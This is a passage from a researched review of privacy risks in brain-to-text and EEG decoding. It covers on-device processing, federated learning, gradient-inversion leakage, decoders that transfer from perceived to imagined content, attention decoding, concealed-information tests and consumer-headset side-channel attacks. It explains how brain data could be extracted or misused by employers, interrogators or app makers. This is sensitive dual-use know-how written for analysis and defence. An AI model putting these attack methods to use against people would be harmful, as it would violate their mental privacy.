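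*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a similar system, in which a wearable sends sound and photographs over Wi-Fi to a paired phone. The phone runs speech recognition, image analysis and a language model without any cloud service. An EEG headset would probably need a similar link, so "on the device" often means on two devices connected by radio.

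### Local decoding for implants

Local processing matters more for implants, because the text they produce is mostly right. *BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) adapted Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, to recordings from electrodes in the speech motor cortex. The system can produce text in two ways.

One decoding method predicts speech sounds, then scores possible sentences against a huge table of how often words occur in sequence. The scoring takes about 300 GB of memory and 750 milliseconds. Another method uses Whisper to produce the words directly, which takes about 2 GB of graphics memory and 50 milliseconds. On the Brain-to-Text '25 competition sentences, the word error rate was 5.2% for the first method and 8.7% for the second.

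A small local decoder makes about two-thirds more errors than a large one, getting roughly one word in every eleven or twelve wrong. Some people would accept that for private conversation, but someone dictating instructions about medication might not. A user could also keep a 300 GB computer at home, which would be just as local but hard to carry on a wheelchair.

Boccato and colleagues present local decoding as a way to address privacy concerns about the cloud. They also say that users can disrupt decoding by silently counting or talking to themselves, but do not report testing this on their own decoder. They suggest "mental passwords" as future work.

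### Training on many people without collecting their recordings

A decoder that never sends anything back also contributes nothing to the next version. Federated learning is an attempt to get the benefit of many users' data without gathering their recordings in one place:

1. A server sends the current decoder to each participating device.
2. The device trains its copy on its own user's recordings, which stay where they are.
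3. The device returns an update. This can be the decoder's new settings, or a gradient, which lists how the error would change if each setting changed slightly.
4. The server combines the updates into a new decoder and starts again.

In the standard version, the server takes a weighted average. If device $k$ has $n_k$ recordings out of a total of $N$, and returns the settings $\theta_k$, then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

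Keeping brain data on the user's device can work very well with EEG. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, tested a federated method on five datasets in which people imagined movements or responded to target stimuli. It was more accurate on new people than 14 alternatives, including seven that pooled everyone's recordings. They assumed a trustworthy server, such as a hospital's. They tested the method against small changes to the EEG that make a decoder fail, but not against attempts to recover somebody's data from the model updates sent to the server.

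Strictly speaking, federated learning isn't local-only processing, because each update comes from brain data. A very simple decoder shows how much an update can reveal. Suppose the decoder multiplies each EEG feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds a constant $b$, and compares the total with the correct answer $y$. Write $e = \sum_j w_j x_j + b - y$ for its mistake and $L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ for the error that training reduces. The gradient from one recording is then

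$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = e\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

The server can recover $x_j$ exactly by dividing the first number by the second. If the features are 3, −1 and 2 and the mistake is 0.5, the device sends 1.5, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. Dividing the first three by the last gives the server the features, even though the recording never left the device.

Attackers can't recover a recording by simple division when the gradient is averaged over several recordings or the decoder has many layers. In those cases, they use gradient inversion. They start with a random guess at the recording, calculate the gradient it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the real one.

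Researchers disagree about how well this works in practice. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that the most practical attacks, in which the server only examines what the devices send, reconstruct data poorly. The attacks are harder when devices train on larger batches of data or for several steps before sending anything. Some stronger attacks require the server to tamper with the model it sends out, which the devices can check for.

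Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, blame those poor results on weak search methods. A model usually has far more settings than a single input has values, so probably only one input fits the gradient, and the attacker has to find it. Their attack matches only part of the gradient at a time, and recovered detailed data under conditions taken from real federated systems. They also note that training for several steps doesn't hide the gradient completely, because the server can estimate it by subtracting the old settings from the new ones.

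The result from Fan and colleagues is more worrying because users can't detect a server that only observes. But these experiments used images, and it is still uncertain how much of an EEG recording someone could rebuild this way.

An attacker might also seek information that is easier to recover than the full recording. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* cites work in which model updates revealed traits such as gender or location. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine leaks from many rounds of training, and others that recover text from language model updates. Text leaks are a particular concern for brain-to-text decoders because they learn from recordings paired with the correct sentences, so each update depends on the user's sentences as well as their brain activity.

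*Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) examined what a decoder's settings reveal about its owner. The decoders had only 128 settings each and turned electrical signals from forearm muscles, not brain signals, into movements of a cursor on a screen. When 14 people each had a decoder trained only on their own data, a classifier identified the owner from the settings every time. It never could when the decoders were trained with federated learning, apparently because they ended up almost identical. The federated decoders were also more accurate.

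These results came from stored recordings. In a live test with 16 people, federated training still made the decoders harder to link to a person, but the cursor followed its target much less accurately. Only one person could use the equipment at a time, so the server could not average simultaneous updates from several people.

A decoder that has adapted to one user, like each of the 14 individually trained decoders, may identify that user even after the device has deleted every recording. If the phone backs up its apps to the cloud, the backup may include the decoder's learned settings.

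Developers can reduce leakage from updates with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update from many devices. Fan and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of extra computing and communication, and that a dishonest server may be able to get around it. Developers can also add noise for differential privacy, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Sun and colleagues stress that without such additions, federated learning restricts where the raw data go but puts no firm limit on what others can infer from the updates.

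### Who could still get at the data

How much local processing protects someone depends on who they need protection from. The table assumes that the language model is local as well.

| Adversary | What local-only processing prevents | What the adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on the internet | Interception of recordings or words | Intercept a badly secured link between headset and phone, if close enough |
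| Cloud provider | Any access to brain data | Nothing, unless backups or updates include it |
| Device maker that controls updates | Routine collection | Send an update that turns uploading on |
| Employer that owns the device | Access by outside companies | Install software, read the output and open the storage |
| Police who seize the device | Requests to a company for the same data | Search whatever the device has stored |
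| Someone who forces the wearer to use it | Almost nothing | Run the decoder and read the result |

On-device processing protects wearers more from outsiders than from anyone who has power over the device or the wearer. For example, if a company buys headsets and laptops for its staff, a manager can read an employee's fatigue scores on the same laptop that processed the brain data. The safeguard therefore depends on the user controlling the device.

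Protecting users from the device maker is harder, because they need its software updates. An update might fix a security flaw, but the maker could use the same channel to add a feature that uploads recordings "to improve accuracy". Even if the current software processes brain data only on the device, the maker can change that, perhaps after a takeover or a government order. A user could keep the device offline, but would then miss the security fixes.

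Storing recordings only on the user's device makes it harder for police to obtain them secretly. Police can approach a company without the user's knowledge, but to get recordings from the device they have to find and seize it, which the user will usually notice. However, if the device has stored two years of recordings without the user realizing, police who seize it get all of them at once.

Light local decoders also help people who want to decode someone's brain activity against their will. An interrogator using a cloud service leaves records with the provider, which could notice the abuse, cut off the account or answer a court order. With a local decoder, the interrogator needs only the prisoner's cooperation. These decoders need little computing power. BrainWhisperer's light route fits on a modest graphics card, and Murhekar and colleagues trained the adjustable part of SENSE in five minutes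 on an ordinary processor with 8 GB of memory. They have also released their code, as have Murhekar and Mishra.

Local processing is still a reasonable idea. Cloud providers can't be relied on to police their customers, and an abusive government may control the provider anyway. An interrogator's main obstacles are still the recording equipment and the poor accuracy of decoding without an implant. But Murhekar and Mishra present local processing as a safeguard against non-consensual monitoring, and it does nothing to stop someone who has the device in front of them.

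### Secure hardware, deletion and user-held keys

Some of the gaps in the table have partial remedies. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the rest of the device read its memory. If the decoder runs there, spyware on the phone can't simply copy the EEG as the phone processes it. The EEG still has to reach the protected area, so the headset should encrypt it before sending it.

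Such hardware can also produce a signed statement of which program is running, known as attestation. This could help protect users from a device maker's update that makes the decoder upload their data. Independent experts could inspect a version of the decoder, confirm that it uploads nothing, and publish its digital fingerprint. The headset would then release EEG only to a program with an approved fingerprint. The user, or someone the user trusts, must decide which versions to approve, because if the maker decides, attestation only proves that the maker's latest program is running. The secure hardware also doesn't protect the decoded sentence once it appears on a screen for the user to read.

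Deleting brain data keeps it from anyone who might seek it later, including police, thieves and future owners of the company. In a system like SYNAPSE, the device would have to delete the raw recording, the 512 numbers, the word lists, the prompts and any log of the finished sentences. A decoder that has adapted to its user should also be deleted when that person stops using it.

For people with implants, deleting brain data immediately would make decoding less accurate, because the signals from their electrodes drift. BrainWhisperer learns a separate correction for each day of recording, which requires recent recordings paired with known text. A device could keep a few days of these recordings and delete the rest, which would leave much less to seize than a complete archive.

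Encrypting the stored data with a key that only the user holds would prevent the maker or a thief from reading a locked device or its backups, and destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable. But the device has to decrypt the data to use them, so encryption offers little protection while the decoder is running. Someone who can force the wearer to use the decoder can probably also force them to unlock it.

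A person with severe paralysis may not be able to enter a passphrase without the decoder that the passphrase unlocks. They could use an eye tracker if they can still move their eyes, or a keyword they say silently, but detecting the keyword requires part of the decoder to run before it is unlocked. A carer may end up holding the passphrase, and could then read everything on the device.

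## Limiting decoding to what a person sees or hears

Running a decoder only on the user's laptop does not restrict what the decoded text is about, because the decoder still produces text from any recording it receives. Murhekar and Mishra try to restrict the content with their other safeguard for SYNAPSE, which is to decode only what a person sees.

Limiting decoding to what a person sees or hears is appealing because this is usually less private than what they think. If a volunteer is looking at a photograph of a daisy, anyone standing behind them can see it too. Some of what people see is private, such as a letter from a clinic, but a device that recovers the letter still seems less alarming than one that recovers what the recipient thinks about it.

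A lot of non-invasive research stays within this limit because perceived content is easier to study. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones, 2025) used four MEG and EEG datasets, all recorded while people listened to speech, so its decoder handles heard speech and not inner speech. Yet the stated goal of the work is to restore communication to paralysed people without surgery. Reaching it would eventually require going beyond the limit, because paralysed people need to communicate words of their own.

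### A limit on training, not on use

The perceived-only limit describes which recordings the developers used for training and which task they tested. It usually doesn't correspond to anything in the program. A trained decoder is a function

$$\hat y = f_\theta(x)$$

that turns a recording $x$ into a text $\hat y$, using settings $\theta$ learned from perceived content. Nothing in $x$ indicates whether the person was listening to a voice or remembering one.

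Jayalath and colleagues' decoder, for example, matches each segment of the recording to a word, and a language model helps choose the sentence. Neither step checks whether there was any sound. SYNAPSE likewise picks the 15 closest words whatever its wearer is doing.

Researchers have to test whether a decoder trained only on what people see or hear also produces meaningful output when they are only imagining. If imagined speech produced brain activity unrelated to that of heard speech, the decoder could not decode it. But a promise to restrict the training data this way offers little protection if the two kinds of activity are similar enough.

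Some developers hope that inner speech produces brain activity similar to that produced by reading and listening. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, trained a decoder only on words that a person read from a screen. They plan to add recordings of listening, check that the decoder works across reading and listening, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of inner-speech recordings. They compare this to training a language model on a huge amount of cheap text before refining it with data that are expensive to collect.

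Their current decoder complies fully with the perceived-only limit, and it is also the first stage of a project to decode inner monologue.

### Why a decoder can transfer to imagination

Imagining a scene reuses some of the brain activity involved in seeing it. A deliberately crude model shows why this matters. Suppose that

$$x_{\text{perceived}} = s + m, \qquad x_{\text{imagined}} = a\,m$$

where $s$ is sensory activity that occurs only with a real sight or sound, $m$ is activity related to the meaning, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. A linear decoder multiplies the recording by a set of weights $w$. With an imagined scene it computes $a\,(w \cdot m)$.

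If the decoder learned to rely on sensory activity alone, $w \cdot m$ is close to zero and the output reveals nothing about the imagined scene. If it relies on meaning, it receives the same information as before, but the signal is weaker and noise obscures it more easily. Semantic decoders are meant to use meaning, so they should be the most likely to work on imagined content.

The division isn't this clean, since imagery can also involve sensory areas, but some shared activity isn't necessarily enough to identify a thought. In *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech*, Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma (2026) examined recordings from one person with implanted electrodes who spoke, mimed and imagined 100 sentences in Mandarin. They trained a linear decoder on each condition to reconstruct how the sound of the sentence rises and falls. Every decoder did better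 than a shuffled control in all three conditions, so the conditions clearly share some neural activity.

The researchers then tested whether they could identify the right sentence from its reconstruction, using a score on which zero is chance. A decoder trained and tested on spoken sentences scored 0.32. A decoder trained on mimed sentences scored 0.13 on mimed sentences but −0.01 on imagined ones. The reconstructions of imagined speech resembled their targets a little, but not distinctively enough to identify the sentence.

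Even a decoder trained on imagined sentences scored only 0.07 on them. These results come from one person and concern speaking rather than listening, but they show why "above chance" can mean very different things depending on the test.

### Stories, films and memories in the scanner

The best-known evidence against the limit comes from an fMRI decoder that Tang and colleagues trained only on stories that people heard. Its three volunteers also silently told themselves five one-minute stories in the scanner. The researchers compared the decoder's output with the text of the same stories, which the volunteers told aloud outside the scanner. For every scan, the output was closest to the story the volunteer had been imagining, whereas guessing would pick the right story 20% of the time.

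The decoder had no training on imagined speech, so the limit clearly failed here. The test was also easy, because a minute of fMRI contains many chances to pick up a hint, and a few correct hints are enough to choose among five known stories.

The same volunteers watched four short films without sound, and the decoder's output resembled written descriptions of the films more closely than chance would predict. Decoding these films stays within the limit, because the volunteers were seeing them. But the result shows that a decoder's training data don't determine what it will work on, so a developer who had promised that this one would decode only heard speech would have been wrong.

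*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used fMRI recordings to generate text descriptions of videos that people were watching. Linear models learned to convert the recordings into the numbers that a language model computes from the videos' captions. To turn a new recording into a description, the method starts with a candidate text and repeatedly changes words to find a description whose numbers match those decoded from the brain. The same method could describe videos that people were recalling.

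Horikawa's decoder described viewed videos accurately even without signals from the brain's usual language areas. People therefore can't count on hiding a memory by not putting it into words. For the same reason, Horikawa suggests that the method could help people who have lost language communicate through nonverbal thought.

In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues measured how much accuracy a decoder loses when a person imagines a scene instead of viewing a picture or caption. Six people each saw more than 8,000 items, some as pictures and some as short captions, and the researchers trained decoders only on fMRI recordings made during this viewing. Each person also chose three captions that described scenes, learned a number for each, and later imagined the matching scene for ten seconds when its number appeared, about 26 times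 per scene.

The researchers scored the decoders by pairwise accuracy, which is how often a decoder's output is closer to the correct scene than to an alternative. Guessing would score 50%. With only the three imagined scenes as candidates, accuracy averaged 84.5%. Adding 70 more scenes lowered it to 72.5%, which puts the correct scene about 21st out of 73 on average.

The researchers also reached the higher figure by rescaling the outputs for the three imagined scenes relative to one another, which exaggerated the differences between them. Without rescaling, accuracy was much lower. Someone trying to decode a single unknown thought could not rescale the output this way, because they would have no other thoughts to compare it with.

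Decoders trained on both pictures and captions scored 72.5% on imagined scenes, compared with 69.4% for those trained only on pictures and 70.0% for those trained only on captions. This supports the idea that meaning carries over best, because training on both encourages a decoder to use whatever the two have in common. A developer who combines data from reading, listening and watching to improve a product meant to decode only perception may therefore also make it better at decoding imagination.

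In the training data collected by Nikolaus and colleagues, volunteers had to press a button when a caption matched the picture before it, or a picture matched the caption before it. The researchers note that this may have led volunteers to visualise the scenes they read about, or silently describe the ones they saw. If so, the "perceived" recordings already contained some mental images or silent descriptions, and a developer couldn't remove these by checking what had been on the screen.

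Imagination can affect a decoder's output even while the user is looking at something else. In *Voluntary control of semantic neural representations by imagery with conflicting visual stimulation*, researchers trained decoders on recordings made from implanted electrodes while people watched an hour of video. They then examined how imagining a picture changed the decoders' output in 13 people. Four of them also did a real-time test in which the output determined which picture they saw. A decoder like this might mix what a user is daydreaming about into its description of what is on the screen in front of them.

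### Converting imagined speech into heard speech

In all these tests, researchers applied a decoder trained on perceived content to internal content more or less directly. Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026), in *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, added a converter in front of the decoder instead. The method has four steps:

1. **Recording both conditions.** The researchers recruited 17 trained musicians, who memorised two melodies and two excerpts from the poem *A Visit from St. Nicholas*. In the MEG scanner they heard each item ten times and imagined it ten times, for 27 seconds each time. A clock-like display helped them keep the tempo.
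2. **Learning the conversion.** A model learned to turn a recording of someone imagining an item into the recording expected when they hear it. The researchers left one person out and trained the model on the others.
3. **Training a word decoder.** A separate network learned, from the listening recordings only, to rank 76 words from the poems. It received one second of MEG around the start of each word.
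4. **Combining the two.** The converter changed the left-out person's imagined recording into a predicted listening recording, and the word decoder processed the result.

If $Y$ is the real listening recording and $\hat Y$ is the converter's prediction, training minimises

$$L = \text{MSE}(\hat Y, Y) + 0.5\,\bigl(1 - r(\hat Y, Y)\bigr)$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the two recordings, and $r$ is their correlation. The formula therefore favors predictions that have the right size and that rise and fall at the right moments.

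The word decoder needs no labels for imagined speech, but the converter in step 2 does, although Maghsoudi and Shamma describe the method as needing none. The converter learns from recordings of other people imagining known items. Somebody has to tell those people what to imagine and when to start, and the researchers have to pair each recording with the matching sound. The person whose imagined speech is decoded doesn't need to contribute any training data.

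If decoding is limited to what a person sees or hears, step 3 is the worrying part. A developer who respects that limit would build exactly the word decoder used in step 3, and someone else could later supply the converter without changing the decoder.

The results so far are weak. To see how much information survived, the researchers tried to identify which of the four items each recording belonged to, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 72% of the time with listening recordings. With imagined recordings, they were right 30% of the time before conversion, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing, and 34% after conversion, which was statistically better than guessing. The test matched each converted recording against the person's own listening recordings, so it needed some data from that person even though the converter did not.

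Word decoding was above chance for every left-out person, but much worse than with heard words. Even for heard words, the best version of the decoder ranked the correct word first only 9% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, and in the top ten 54% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

Some of the word result may also reflect timing rather than imagined speech. Each word always came at the same point in the 27 seconds, so anything in the recording that tracks elapsed time, such as a response to the moving clock, could help to rank the words. The researchers trained control converters on mismatched recordings, and the real converters predicted listening activity better than these did. But they compared the word rankings with uniform guessing, which doesn't rule out a timing cue.

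Two of the six types of converter did better than their controls on new people but not on new recordings from people in their training data, even though the second test should have been easier. Maghsoudi and Shamma suspect that these two learned slow changes in the recordings instead of a true relation between imagining and hearing.

Still, all six types improved as the researchers added more people, with no sign of levelling off. The method has also become easier to apply to new people. Maghsoudi, Rezaeizadeh and Shamma (2025), in *A Convolutional Framework for Mapping Imagined Auditory MEG into Listened Brain Responses*, had to calibrate their converter on some of the new person's recordings. With 11 musicians, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.0113 with the real listening activity, which accounts for roughly 0.01% of the variation in the signal. The correlation for a shuffled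 control was 0.0063.

### Failures to decode inner speech

Some well-designed studies have been unable to decode inner speech. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Csaky and colleagues, who collected an unusually large amount of EEG and MEG from one person using five words. When the person read the words silently, decoders identified 30% to 40% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. When the person said the words in their head, a wide range of methods did essentially no better than chance. Without a working inner-speech decoder for comparison, the researchers couldn't test whether a reading decoder transfers to inner speech.

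Timing is probably a large part of the problem. If someone reports having just thought "I like bananas", the thought may have come 0.4 or 1.5 seconds before the report. To test the effect of such timing errors, Marquardt and colleagues randomly shifted the recordings by up to 0.1 seconds while training their reading decoder, which cut its advantage over chance by 39%.

This may also explain why fMRI has done better than EEG or MEG in tests of imagination, since fMRI is too slow for a half-second error to matter much.

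Timing is also why Maghsoudi and Shamma chose musicians, who can keep time in their heads. The researchers' converter might do considerably worse on people without musical training.

Another obstacle is that a decoder for reading may depend on what the words look like. Marquardt and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues (2019), who found that the EEG signals that distinguished 80 written words reflected the words' visual similarity, not their meaning. A decoder that relied entirely on such signals would not work on inner speech, because inner speech has no visible letters. In the crude model above, its weights would respond only to $s$.

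Marquardt and colleagues tried to keep their decoder from relying on how words look by changing the font, size and colour at random for every word. Their one volunteer read Sherlock Holmes stories for about 49 hours. In the simplest test, without the surrounding text, the decoder's ten best guesses included the correct word 24.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the researchers shuffled the EEG. Removing the four electrodes nearest the visual areas cut this advantage over shuffled EEG by about a third. So some of the signal probably comes from seeing the words, and it is unclear how much of the rest concerns meaning.

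The decoder's advantage roughly doubled when the researchers used all their data instead of a tenth of it, so they suspect that attempts to decode inner speech failed for lack of data. They may be right, but more reading data won't help with inner speech if it just makes the decoder better at recognising letters. Their planned test of transfer between reading and listening should help settle this.

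*Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Its decoder combines the recording with information about the shape of the cortex, which constrains how activity can spread across it. MEG sensors recorded six people as they read a text for five seconds and then imagined its content for four. The decoder picked the right category out of three 48% of the time using only recordings from the imagination period. A competing system scored 33%, the same as guessing.

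This is evidence that MEG can pick up something during cued imagination, but it doesn't test whether decoding can be limited to what a person sees or hears, because the researchers fitted the final classifier to recordings of imagined speech. The volunteers had also just read the text, so brain activity left over from reading could have contributed to the result. Marquardt and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier MEG study in which people imagined a phrase immediately after perceiving it.

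In a different experiment, Guo and colleagues tested transfer by training models on pictures that eight people viewed, then using them to reconstruct pictures that the same people imagined. The reconstructions were closer to the intended pictures than a rival method's were, but that comparison doesn't show how far above chance either method performed.

| Test | People | Training data for the decoder | Result on internal content | Guessing |
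|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: imagined stories, fMRI | 3 | Heard stories | Right story out of five every time | 20% |
| Nikolaus and colleagues: imagined scenes, fMRI | 6 | Pictures and captions | 72.5% pairwise accuracy among 73 scenes | 50% |
| Maghsoudi and Shamma: imagined melodies and poems, MEG | 17 recruited | Other people's imagined and heard recordings | Right item out of four 34% of the time | 25% |
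| Guo and colleagues: imagined text, MEG | 6 | Imagined text | Right category out of three 48% of the time | 33% |
| Csaky and colleagues: inner speech, EEG and MEG | 1 | Inner speech | Near chance with five words | 20% |

### Cued imagination and spontaneous thought

In nearly all these tests, researchers told volunteers what to imagine, or at least gave them a short list to choose from. The volunteers had usually rehearsed the material, and the researchers knew the right answer and often knew when the volunteers began imagining it. None of this applies to someone's thoughts on the bus home, which may also jump between topics or never form sentences.

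A basic reason spontaneous thought is harder to decode is that training a decoder on it directly would require recordings paired with an exact transcript of what the person was thinking. Marquardt and colleagues point out that producing that transcript would require the device researchers are trying to build. Asking people afterwards gives an approximate transcript without the timing. Cueing them gives better timing, but the recording then includes the brain's response to the cue.

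The gap may be smaller for simple material. Marquardt and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which Jones and Voets (2021) trained networks on prompted inner speech. The networks decoded inner speech that people generated themselves about as well as a repeat of the prompted task. But the volunteers were still performing a task in a scanner, which is very different from having an unguarded thought.

Guo and colleagues also decoded "self-generated thought" from two fMRI datasets of 31 and 26 people. Their decoder classified the type of thought, such as recalling one's own past or imagining a future event, and partly predicted how vivid or pleasant people said the experience was. It didn't identify the specific memory or event, but an employer could still misuse a record of when someone has unpleasant thoughts.

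Cued results are more relevant to interrogation than to covert monitoring, because a question is a cue. A prisoner asked where they spent Tuesday night will probably think of the place, whether or not they answer. The interrogator knows when the question ended and may be considering only five addresses. Decoding the answer would then resemble choosing among five imagined stories, although the prisoner hasn't rehearsed the answer and could deliberately think of something else.

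### What the limit protects

Inner speech is fairly safe at present for people recorded with EEG or MEG, because the signals are weak and the timing of the speech is unknown. Developers' promises add little to this protection. With fMRI, the limit has already failed, as decoders have recovered the gist of rehearsed stories, recalled videos and imagined scenes, or picked the right one from a list.

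Even a decoder that worked only during perception could reveal a person's private reaction to what they saw or heard. Guo and colleagues predicted how 30 people rated the same films for fear, happiness and other feelings. After they subtracted the part of each rating that viewers shared, the predictions still tracked individual differences.

The limit does more good as a rule about collecting data. The converter built by Maghsoudi and Shamma needs recordings of people imagining known material, and the plan described by Marquardt and colleagues ends with a set of inner-speech recordings. Both kinds of recording are slow and expensive to make. If developers refused to collect, buy or share them, adapting a decoder to internal content would be considerably harder. It would still be possible, because the decoder built by Tang and colleagues needed no recordings of imagined speech for training.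 A complete refusal would also block research for patients who can communicate only through internal speech.

### Making the limit enforceable

A developer who relies on this limit should at least test it before release. They could record volunteers as they recall films, rehearse sentences or imagine pictures, run the finished decoder on those recordings, and compare its output with what it produces from noise and mismatched recordings. If the decoder does better on the real recordings, it isn't limited to what a person sees or hears, regardless of its training data.

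A small test would pass almost any decoder. Suppose that a decoder identifies one of four imagined items 30% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} + 0.84\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 480$$

independent trials. Repeated trials from the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. A test with ten volunteers and a few scenes each could easily find "no significant decoding" in a system that leaks.

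The test should also include attackers who try to adapt the decoder. In the four-item test by Maghsoudi and Shamma, imagined recordings seemed to reveal nothing reliable until the researchers added a converter. A developer who tested only the unconverted recordings would have concluded that the limit held. Someone with access to the decoder's settings could also retrain it on imagined speech, so a pass would apply only to the version tested. Requiring signed approval of software, as described for local processing, could stop a device from running any other version.

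Such tests require recordings of imagined content paired with the correct answers, which is also what somebody needs to build a converter. An independent laboratory could keep the recordings from developers and run the tests itself. It would need to repeat the tests as methods improve, since a decoder that passed in 2026 might fail against a better converter two years later.

Developers could also build this limit into some products. A device with a microphone could compare the decoded words with the speech around the wearer and delete everything that didn't match. It could still reveal which of two conversations the wearer was following, but it couldn't output a sentence that nobody had said aloud. However, the microphone would always be on and would record everyone nearby. The limit would also apply only to the decoder's output, not to the EEG data used to produce it.

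## What a response to a sight or sound reveals

Even a decoder that picked up only what its wearer saw or heard could expose private facts. It could reveal that someone was reading about divorce law on a phone or listening to a sermon through earphones, which people nearby can't see or hear. A month of such content could reveal an illness or an affair.

A website or streaming service often already has a record of what it has shown or played to a person. But the record doesn't show whether the person paid attention, or whether a name on the page meant something to them. Brain responses can reveal both without anyone having to decode a sentence.

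Everyone in a waiting room may see the same campaign poster, but their reactions to it are usually private. Mecacci and Haselager list brain-reading studies of political preferences and sexual orientation.

### Digits heard through a headset

Phones ask for permission before an app can use the microphone, and they show when it is recording. Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues point out in *BrainPhone* (2026) that an app connected to an EEG headset faces neither control. To find out what such an app could learn, they played recorded digits to 20 people wearing a 14-electrode consumer headset. A classifier using four of the electrodes identified the digit 86.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another identified whether the voice was a man's or a woman's 93.3% of the time.

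These scores are probably much too high, because the training and test data overlapped, as in some profiling studies. Each digit supplied about 60 data points, and the researchers didn't keep points from the same digit together when they split the data. The classifier could therefore recognise a half-second of EEG from its training without recognising the digit. Each person's recordings also all came from a single day.

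Mandal and colleagues also list an earlier attack that inferred, with up to 99.8% accuracy, which of only three categories of news story a person was reading. The category reveals far less than the article itself, but a person's choice of topics over several months could suggest what they are worried about.

### Following one voice among several

Attention decoding estimates which of several sights or sounds a person is concentrating on. With two people talking at once, a listener's brain activity usually follows the rises and falls in loudness of the attended voice more closely. A decoder can use the EEG to reconstruct a loudness curve $\hat s$ and compare it with the curve $s_k$ of each voice:

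$$\hat k = \arg\max_k\; r(\hat s, s_k)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two curves, and $\hat k$ is the voice that matches best. If the correlations are 0.12 and 0.05, the decoder picks the first voice. Both correlations are small, but the decoder only has to choose between two voices, and it can use a longer recording if the first few seconds are unclear.

Detecting which voice a person is listening to could help people with hearing loss, because a hearing aid could then amplify that voice. Mandal and colleagues mention NeuroHeed, which uses EEG to extract the attended voice from a mixture of voices. In a meeting, a manager could use the same method to learn that an employee was listening to two colleagues discuss their pay instead of to the presentation. The manager would need a recording of both the discussion and the presentation, but the decoder wouldn't need to recover any words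 from the employee's brain activity.

EEG also detects attention to pictures and letters. In a P300 speller, designed for people with severe paralysis, the rows and columns of a grid of letters flash in turn while the user concentrates on one letter. The EEG shows a stronger response whenever that letter flashes.

### The P300 and recognition tests

The speller depends on the P300, a peak in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something that matters to them. The delay varies with the person and the item. In a speller, a letter matters because the user has chosen it. But a person's own name or a familiar face can produce a P300 even when the person hasn't been told to look for it.

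Recognition tests, which researchers call concealed information tests, make use of this. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, describe the usual version, which mixes three kinds of item:

- **Probes** are details of the event that should mean something only to a person who knows about it.
- **Irrelevant items** are similar but have nothing to do with the event.
- **Targets** are items that the examiner has told everyone to watch for. They should always produce a P300, which confirms that the recording works.

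Suppose someone has stolen a violin from a school, and the police have kept the missing item secret. They show a suspect the words "violin", "trumpet", "harp", "clarinet" and "drum" in random order, $n$ times each. In this invented example, a meaningful word raises the voltage by an average of 4 microvolts more than a neutral one, but individual responses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. The standard error of the difference between "violin" and the average of the other four words is

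$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{4n}} \approx \frac{11.2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If each word is shown once, the standard error is 11.2 microvolts, so a difference of 4 microvolts can't be distinguished from noise. With 50 showings, the standard error falls to about 1.6, and the same difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If the violin meant nothing to the suspect, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. Murphy and Rissman say that a reliable P300 typically takes several hundred presentations in total, which is consistent with the 250 in this example.

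The police could not have learned from this test that the missing item was a violin, because they had to put the word on the list themselves. The test also uses only perceived content, so a device held to the perceived-only limit could still run it.

Repeating the test reduces random noise but doesn't show why a word is meaningful. If the suspect's daughter plays the violin, the response will remain however often the word is shown. Examiners can reduce this risk by testing several details. With four details and five options for each, only 1 in 625 innocent people would, by chance, respond most strongly to the crime-related option every time. This assumes that an innocent person has no reason to recognise any of the details.

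### Guessing private facts with a gaming headset

Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, were the first to try this with a consumer headset. They showed 28 computer science students numbers, months, maps, faces and pictures related to banks, then ranked the options by the strength of the brain response to each.

The top-ranked option matched the first digit of the student's PIN about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It matched the month of birth almost 60% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

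Martinovic and colleagues measured the information gained as a reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty expressed in bits. If $K$ options are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 K$, so a single digit has 3.3 bits. Their best classifier reduced entropy by about 10% to 20% in most of the tests and by 43% for the month of birth. For an attacker, a 20% reduction is equivalent to narrowing a digit from ten equally likely options to about six, and the 43% reduction is equivalent to narrowing the month of birth from twelve options to about four.

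With so few people, this measure exaggerates the gain. If a classifier ranked ten options at random for 28 people, the correct answer would land in some positions more often than others by chance, and the calculation would show a reduction of about 7% on average. Two less accurate versions of the attack had reductions of 7% to 18%, so the lowest could be entirely due to chance.

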